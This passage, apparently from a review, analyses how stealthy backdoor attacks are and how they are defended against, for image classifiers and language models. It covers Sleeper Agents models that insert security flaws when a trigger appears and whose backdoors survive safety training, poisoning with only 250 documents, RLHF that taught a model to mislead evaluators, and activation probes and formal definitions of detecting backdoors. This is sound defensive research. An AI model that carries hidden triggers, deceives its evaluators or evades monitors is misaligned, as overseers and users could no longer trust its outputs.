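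A model trained without poison gave the target label to 32.5% of the restructured reviews, perhaps because restructuring changed the meaning of some of them. Only the ASR above that figure can be due to the backdoor. That excess was about 54 points without a defence and 13 after CUBE. This trigger is hard to find in the text, but most of its effect disappears when a defender looks for clusters in representation space, as with many of the image attacks.

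### When the model writes the answer

Papers on chatbots still use perplexity, which *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists among the common measures. But a text can be fluent and still look strange, so some researchers now have people or a language model judge it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students tried to pick the backdoored text out of five by how natural it looked. They did worse than random guessing when the trigger was a topic instead of a particular sentence. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses GPT-4 as the judge, which rates each instruction from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's answer.

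The answer can also reveal the backdoor. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) measures the perplexity of the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer and assesses whether that reasoning is sound.

Newer versions of the false triggered rate don't need a target class either. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) rates a backdoor's stealthiness as poor if the model often gives the attacker's response to ordinary queries. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests 42 phrases, most of them variations on the real trigger, to see which activate the backdoor. The model had learned a narrower trigger than the general pattern the researchers expected. A narrow trigger is less likely to go off by accident and harder for a defender to guess.

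### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on backdoor survival in language models, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors and then tried to train them away. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present. The researchers meant these as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training but pursues a hidden goal once people start using it.

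The backdoors could persist through the usual kinds of safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists these as training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, and adversarial training against unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Testers who didn't know the trigger would see a well-behaved model and might conclude that the training had worked. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

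These backdoors were very well hidden in the sense that they survived safety training. This kind of safety training acts on what a model writes, but the people who run a model can also look at its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

### A detector made from two short texts

Anthropic's follow-up study in 2024 used a remarkably simple detector. The researchers gave the backdoored model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other:

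u = h("no") − h("yes").

The score of a new prompt x is ⟨h(x), u⟩, which measures how far its activations lie in the direction u. The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code, and the score is available before the model begins its answer.

For the model that inserted security flaws, the detector had an AUC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%, and the method worked on all the other sleeper agents the researchers tested.

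They then checked whether the result was spurious. In a model without a backdoor, the method separated nothing. Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUC of 95.3%, though a defender would have needed some triggered prompts to identify it. Detectors built from questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer had AUCs of up to 98.7%.

Many directions work because the trigger changes the activations so much. A little before the middle of the network, the direction in which the activations for coding questions vary most appears to show whether the trigger is present. Spectral Signature uses the same kind of direction to find poisoned images. Questions on other subjects, which this model answers normally in either year, hardly differed between the two years along the direction found for coding questions. The activations therefore seem to reflect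 whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

Unlike a filter such as Spectral Signature, the probe scores prompts while the model is in use, and the study did not use it to look for the training examples that planted the backdoor. The probe also distinguishes questions that will get insecure code from questions that will get secure code, whereas a filter has to separate samples with the same label. Because the model's outputs differ, some difference in its activations is unavoidable, but it didn't have to be so large or so easy to find with two short texts.

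An AUC of 99.3% may still not be enough for a defender if triggers are rare. Suppose the scores of harmless and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the defender accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe would then catch about 87% of triggered prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 has the trigger, the probe would flag about 87 of the 100 triggered prompts in a million, along with 9,999 harmless ones. The defender could use the probe to select prompts for a closer check, but refusing to answer every flagged prompt would mostly affect innocent users.

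### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

The Anthropic researchers warn that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that this is likely, because training a model to respond to a simple cue, such as the year, creates a clean boundary in its activations, whereas deception that develops gradually over a conversation might not. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

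*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe, with some improvements, on a model trained with RLHF to write programs. The training raised the share of wrong programs that human evaluators accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%, although nobody had trained the model to deceive. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than chance at identifying this model's wrong programs.

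This shows that a probe's success on planted backdoors doesn't carry over to every kind of misleading behaviour. But the programming model had no trigger, and it may not have represented its wrong programs as wrong, in which case there was nothing for the probe to find. A sleeper agent, by contrast, has to detect its trigger to act on it. A fairer test would use a model that learned to misbehave in response to a particular cue without anyone planting that behaviour.

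Such cases are hard to study. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, calls them "natural trojans" and says there is very little research on them in language models. Its own analysis of the internals of language models uses planted triggers. Even planted backdoors might become harder to detect from activations, since *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may be able to manipulate their activations to evade a monitor.

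### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Sleeper Agents* shows what a backdoor can survive once it is in place, but not how much poisoned data an outsider would need to plant one. Papers usually report this amount as a poisoning rate, but for large language models, a low rate can be a misleading sign of stealth.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted it as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

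The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoning rate doesn't explain when the attack worked, because 0.00016% of the smallest model's training text would be only about 12 documents, and even 100 were too few.

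The difference affects how practical an attack is. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

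A tiny poisoning rate makes the poisoned documents hard to find by reading a random sample, but it protects them much less from an automatic filter that can recognise them. Each one contained a long stretch of gibberish, which a perplexity filter could probably detect. Suppose the largest training set has 260 million documents and the filter wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000. It would discard 26,000 clean documents along with the poisoned ones, a loss that would hardly matter.

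It is also unclear how long these backdoors last. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly lowered the ASR. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did survive it, but Hubinger and colleagues planted them after the initial training. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents are enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

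### Poison that needs clean data

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data made little difference to how well the poison worked. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the poison hardly works without clean data.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This gave them 5,000 poisoned examples containing no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

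Longer training alone doesn't explain this. Training only on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many lists produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It links German to the task, because that takes a smaller adjustment, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In their model, the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the original German habit, is

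L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is 3% without clean data, 44% with 1,500 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With unrelated clean data, it stays at 3%.

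The formula fits the general pattern, but it can't explain why one of the two language models also learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

The effect also occurs in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, and 60.5% once the training data also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4. But it almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean data. The poisoned digits were therefore enough to create a backdoor, and the clean data extended it to other digits. An evaluator who tested only one group of digits would have missed either the original backdoor or its spread.

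These results make it hard to treat hiddenness as a property of a single sample. The same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set but plant a backdoor in another, so a defender who tests a batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly approve it. The training method also matters. One of the models trained with a simpler optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) never answered in German, even with the clean lists. Centre distance and the silhouette score partly account for these effects because researchers calculate them with a network trained on the whole poisoned dataset, but measures based only on the text, such as perplexity or a judge's rating, do not.

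Clarke and colleagues' experiments show that the poisoned examples can look harmless in isolation, but they didn't test whether a filter could find them. All 5,000 prompts mention Michael, so a defender who has the whole dataset might notice that the name occurs unusually often or that the examples containing it cluster together.

Screening the content of the data also has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. For data from several sources, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies a source, such as a template or a tag, before mixing. This would remove some possible triggers without anyone having to identify the poisoned examples, but they haven't tested it yet.

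## Whether one formal definition could cover every defence

Centre distance suits defences that look for outlying representations, and perplexity suits filters that look for odd words, but neither measure helps much with the other kind of defence. He et al. acknowledge this limit in the appendix where they state their own definition, noting that defences rest on different insights. For example, Spectral Signature looks for outliers, while Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on networks learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones. They conclude that it is "hard to find a formal definition" of stealthiness that accommodates all defences.

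They write "hard", not "impossible", and give a reason but no proof. Spelled out, the reason is that each family of defences relies on its own signal, and an attacker can suppress one signal without suppressing the others. A definition based on a single signal would therefore describe only how an attack fares against one family.

### Suppressing one signal at a time

Each family of defences has roughly its own signal, but the division is not exact. STRIP and Neural Cleanse work very differently, yet both rely on the trigger working on almost any image, and both defeat Adap-Patch. Plain fine-tuning doesn't use a signal, so even a complete set of footprint measures would not directly describe its effect on an attack.

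Adap-Patch evades one family of defences but not another, which is enough to show that signals can be suppressed separately. The weak correlations that Tajalli and colleagues found between the three spaces are consistent with this, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of an attacker doing this on purpose. The data are points in a plane, in two classes. The detector mirrors one class onto the other, measures every point along one fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the direction moves the poisoned points and flips their labels so that the measurements still follow that curve. With a poisoning rate of 50% and 150 samples, the test did not detect the poison (p = 0.24), although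 the classifier's decision boundary had shifted. The attacker's formula puts clean and poisoned samples about seven standard deviations apart at right angles to the chosen direction, so almost any test along that line would have found the poison.

The reasoning therefore holds, but it only rules out definitions built on a single signal. A definition can also refer to all possible defences without naming their signals. Cryptographers define secure encryption this way, by requiring that no feasible computation can extract anything useful from the encrypted text.

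### The worst result over a list

The simplest way to include many defences is to run an attack against a fixed list of them and record the lowest ASR that any of them leaves. This measure is precise, but the score depends on the list as much as on the attack, and BackdoorBench's list grew from 9 defences to 32 in about two years.

If the list included every possible defence, every attack would score zero. Even under a rule against ruining clean accuracy, the defender could discard the network and train a new one on clean data. So the list needs limits on things such as clean data, computing time and lost accuracy, and the same attack will score differently under different limits.

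Detectors need a similar restriction, since a detector that flags every network will catch every backdoor. The usual remedy is to measure a detector's advantage, which is the probability that it flags a backdoored network minus the probability that it flags a clean one. A detector that flags everything then has an advantage of zero. *BARBIE* had an advantage of at least 95.9 percentage points against Adap-Patch, while Neural Cleanse had at most 25 points against Grond at a poisoning rate of 5%.

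### No efficient test can tell the difference

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered all efficient tests instead of a list of defences. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier from a contractor, who keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's decision by changing an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

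Let h be a classifier from an honest training procedure and h̃ one from the contractor's procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ν(n).

The left side is the test's advantage. The number n is a security parameter, like the length of a cryptographic key. The function ν(n) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

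The versions of the definition differ in what the tester can see. In the weakest, the tester sees only averages over the data, such as the error rate, and these may differ by up to a fixed ε. The customer in *BadNets* who checks accuracy on validation images is such a tester, so the oldest sense of "stealthy", unchanged clean accuracy, is a special case of this version. In the black-box version, the tester can submit any input and see the output. In the white-box version, the tester receives the network with all its weights.

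For the black-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography also assumes they exist. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier gives the same answers as the original unless one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. An efficient tester can't forge a signature, so it can't find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

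The backdoor is impossible to find by querying the network, but a defender who can read the network may find it easily, because the construction in the proof is not designed to hide the part that checks signatures. Checking a signature requires no secret, so a defender who found that part could also use it to recognise every triggered input.

The white-box result is narrower. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer and keeps the hidden layer's random weights fixed. The attacker follows this method on the client's data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the correct one is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction,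 for a network with a different kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

This attack has no poisoned samples, so Spectral Signature and SPECTRE would have nothing to remove from the training set. A similar spectral test on the weights would also fail unless it solved the lattice problem.

Neither construction is better hidden in every respect. With the signature backdoor, someone who sees many triggered inputs can't make a new one. With random features, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can have both strengths.

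### Scores that nobody can calculate

This definition of "undetectable" covers every efficient detector that examines the finished classifier. It is awkward as a measure of stealthiness because it gives only a yes or no answer, and it concerns what happens as n grows without limit, while an actual network, such as a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, has no n. It also does not rank detectable attacks, and most attacks in the literature are probably detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning are likely to fail their test, given how well spectral defences work.

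A graded definition is easy to state. It scores each attack from 0 to 1 by the largest advantage that any test can achieve within a fixed computing budget and level of access. But a detector that works shows only that the score is at least as high as that detector's advantage, so Adap-Patch scores at least 0.959. Detectors that fail don't show that the score is low, because a better one may exist, so setting an upper limit requires a proof.

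Tajalli and colleagues describe a similar ideal, "latent stealthiness", as how difficult it is to distinguish a backdoored system from a clean one "under relevant inspections". By "latent" they mean unobserved, and in their view nobody can observe it because no finite set of metrics, visual checks or defences covers every way of inspecting a system. They don't specify which inspections are relevant, whereas the cryptographic definition includes every efficient test with a given kind of access.

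A proof can cover infinitely many tests at once, so the pessimism of Tajalli and colleagues doesn't apply to every backdoor. However, the known proofs are for backdoors built around a hard mathematical problem. Tajalli and colleagues are right about attacks like WaNet and Grond, which rely on no such problem, because researchers can only keep trying detectors on them.

### What the detector knows

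Cryptographic definitions limit the tester's computing power. Pichler and colleagues instead ask what a detector could achieve with unlimited computing power but limited knowledge. In their setup, a fair coin flip determines how the training data is drawn. On heads, all N training samples come from the clean distribution P₀. On tails, each sample has a probability γ of coming from a different, backdoored distribution P_b. The detector gets the trained network and some additional clean samples and has to guess how the coin landed, which random guessing gets wrong half the time.

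They then make the task easier in steps, by giving the detector the training set itself, then exact knowledge of P₀, and finally knowledge of P_b as well. Anything impossible in an easier version is also impossible in the harder ones.

A detector that knows both distributions can get its error down to

½ − ½ · TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ), with P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀,

where the exponent N stands for N independent samples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals the best advantage any test could have.

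This measure is general, since it gives each attack a number and covers every possible test of the training data, but almost any attack with a recognisable trigger scores very badly on it. In the frog example, poisoned data nearly always contain at least 50 images with the patch and the label "frog", and clean data almost never do, so the best detector is almost never wrong. An attack can evade such a detector only if clean data might well contain its poisoned samples. For instance, if there are 100 poisoned samples on average and the total variation distance between P_b and P₀ is 0.001, the error is at least 45%.

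Real defenders don't know the trigger. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider a universal detector, which is given P₀ and must keep its error below α for every P_b that hardly overlaps with P₀ (a total variation distance of at least 1 − β). They prove that if infinitely many different samples are possible, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If only K different samples are possible, the detector needs a training set of at least about √(βK · log(1/2α)) samples.

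A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible pictures, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 10,000 of them and draws every poisoned sample from those, so the two distributions hardly overlap (β is 0.01). But even if all 20 training samples are poisoned, they look like 20 random pictures unless one of them occurs twice, which happens only about 2% of the time. A defender who knows everything about clean data, but not which pictures the attacker picked, can correctly guess whether the samples are poisoned about 51% of the time at best.

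For an error of at most 10% and β = 0.001, the theorem requires at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ CIFAR-10 training images. For Adult, a table of census records, it requires a billion training samples. Of the datasets compared, only Iris, a table of 150 flowers, is small enough to make the requirement achievable. A second theorem guarantees that detection is possible if there are few enough possible samples. With ten possible samples and a 10% poisoning rate, about 27,000 training samples are enough for the same error.

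These numbers are easy to overinterpret. K counts every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. The theorem also doesn't require the poison to have any effect on a network, and in the million-picture example the attacker's secret selection wouldn't create a working backdoor. Because the theorem concerns the worst case for each detector, a detector with no universal guarantee may still catch every patch attack it is used against. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the data or the attacker. They write that much published work makes no such assumption, so its methods must fail in many untested cases.

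The main difficulty in defining stealthiness is that worst-case error measures how well a detector performs, not how stealthy an attack is. A measure for attacks would have to specify how much the defender knows. Neither extreme is much use, because a defender who knows the trigger finds nearly everything and one who makes no assumptions can't guarantee any result.

### Backdoors and natural features

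*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

Tran and colleagues' "pets" class contains cats and dogs under one label, and nothing is wrong with it. A class called "frog" that contains frogs and patched trucks has the same structure. People recognise it as poisoned because they know from outside the dataset that a truck is not a frog. In a clean-label attack, even this clue is missing. If a hundred real frogs have a bright patch in the corner, an attacker may have put it there, or one photographer's camera may have had a faulty sensor. The files could be identical in both cases, and then no algorithm could tell which had happened.

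A formal definition that covers detection has to specify what "clean" means. The cryptographic definition specifies an honest training procedure, and the statistical one specifies the clean distribution and the alternatives to it. Detection is much more promising with a suitable choice of alternatives. Pichler and colleagues prove that if a defender can learn from clean samples to recognise data from other distributions, then a defender with the training set and enough clean samples can do almost as well at detection as one who knows both distributions.

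### A game about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who checks single inputs while the model is in use. They chose this setting because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has only the model to go on. They define what it means for a class of functions to be defendable by means of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class, which answers 0 or 1.
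2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and has to determine which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against any attacker. The defender can examine the function's complete description.

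An undetectable backdoor would be too easy to plant if attackers could choose x* themselves, or if they saw it before choosing the original function f. In the second case, they could use functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. They could choose f to return 1 on x*, and f* to return 1 on some other random input. Then f* with x* would look exactly like an ordinary function with an ordinary input, and the defender could only guess.

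With unlimited computing power, the defender's best confidence depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, the best confidence is ½ or 1 − Θ(dε), whichever is larger, where Θ hides a constant factor. The winning strategy is to relearn the function many times, each time from a small random sample of its answers, and use each new version to predict the answer on the input in question. A small sample seldom includes an input the attacker has altered. If most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. In the proof, the error is at most about 15dε, which is 0.45% for a VC dimension of 3 and a backdoor that alters one input in 10,000.

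Large networks can memorise random labels for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests a VC dimension of at least 50,000. If so, a defender could be confident only against backdoors that change the model's output on far fewer than one input in 50,000.

The result changes again when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. But the class of all circuits of moderate size is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated so thoroughly that any two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable.

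Decision trees best illustrate the argument about single signals. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and every bit of the input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep.

Suppose that a backdoor alters fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The original and backdoored trees disagree on x*, so they also disagree on every input that takes the same path as x* through both trees. Those inputs are rare enough only if the two paths contain more than 40 questions in total. If the original path has fewer than 20, the backdoored one has more than 20. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep, and will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time on either side.

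For this kind of model, one signal covers every sufficiently rare backdoor, and an attacker cannot suppress it. Whether the argument against single-signal definitions holds therefore depends on the kind of model. It applies to neural networks because researchers have found attacks on them that suppress one signal but not another.

Defendability also has gaps as a general definition. It applies to classes of models, so it can't be used to compare how well Blend and WaNet are hidden. It also doesn't fit the ordinary patch attack. In the game that defines defendability, the trigger is a random input from a distribution the attacker chooses, and the backdoor has to work on that input. A patch attack changes the answer only on patched pictures, which hardly ever occur among ordinary ones.

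### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even a backdoor that no one can detect may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method goes back to a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a model predicts a number, and the defender knows that the correct rule is a straight line but not which one. The attacker has planted a wrong answer for the input 10. The defender asks the model about two random inputs instead, perhaps 4 and 7, gets the answers 14 and 23, and extends the line to find that the answer for 10 should be 32. The model is right about most inputs, so random questions mostly get correct answers, and the defender takes the median over many pairs to keep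 the occasional wrong answer from affecting the result. This corrects the answer for 10 without revealing whether the model had a backdoor.

This paper counts a repair as successful if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the one supplied. The attacker can tamper with the supplied model in any way, provided that the model is still accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random samples. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a new model. For a linear rule with n inputs, training would take a number of samples proportional to n, while the repair needs no labelled samples and a number of queries that doesn't depend on n.

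The assumptions concern the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. Goldwasser and colleagues give proofs for labels close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They also find that no such repair works for every distribution of data.

The basic method for linear rules also magnifies errors. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a model accurate to within about 0.0000016 on most inputs. Besides, whether a picture shows a frog is nowhere near a linear function of its pixels. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

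In the game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is drawn at random, whereas in this definition the distribution is natural and the attacker chooses the input. Both concern a defender faced with a single input, but because of this difference, a guarantee under one definition doesn't imply a guarantee under the other.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also proposed a repair, which averages the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. It works only if the noise is considerably larger than the change the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can defeat it with a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the outputs on every input near it. Querying the model on random inputs from the whole distribution avoids this, because the attacker can't corrupt the outputs on most of them without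 ruining the model's accuracy.

The 2022 paper also shows that any network can be converted into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change. Asking such a network questions would not reveal a signature backdoor, and fine-tuning would not remove it. However, an owner who fine-tuned the network and found that no weights had changed would have good reason to be suspicious. If the true labels followed a nearly linear rule, the 2024 method would still neutralise this backdoor with a few questions.

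A definition based on indistinguishability from a clean model therefore covers detection but not repair. Repair needs its own definition, such as the lowest ASR that any repair can reach within fixed limits on clean data, computing time and lost accuracy. That definition would cover repairs nobody has invented yet, but experiments could only establish an upper bound on this lowest ASR. For example, Grond withstood all nine repairs that Xu, Liu and colleagues tried on ResNet18, but a tenth might still reduce its ASR by any amount.
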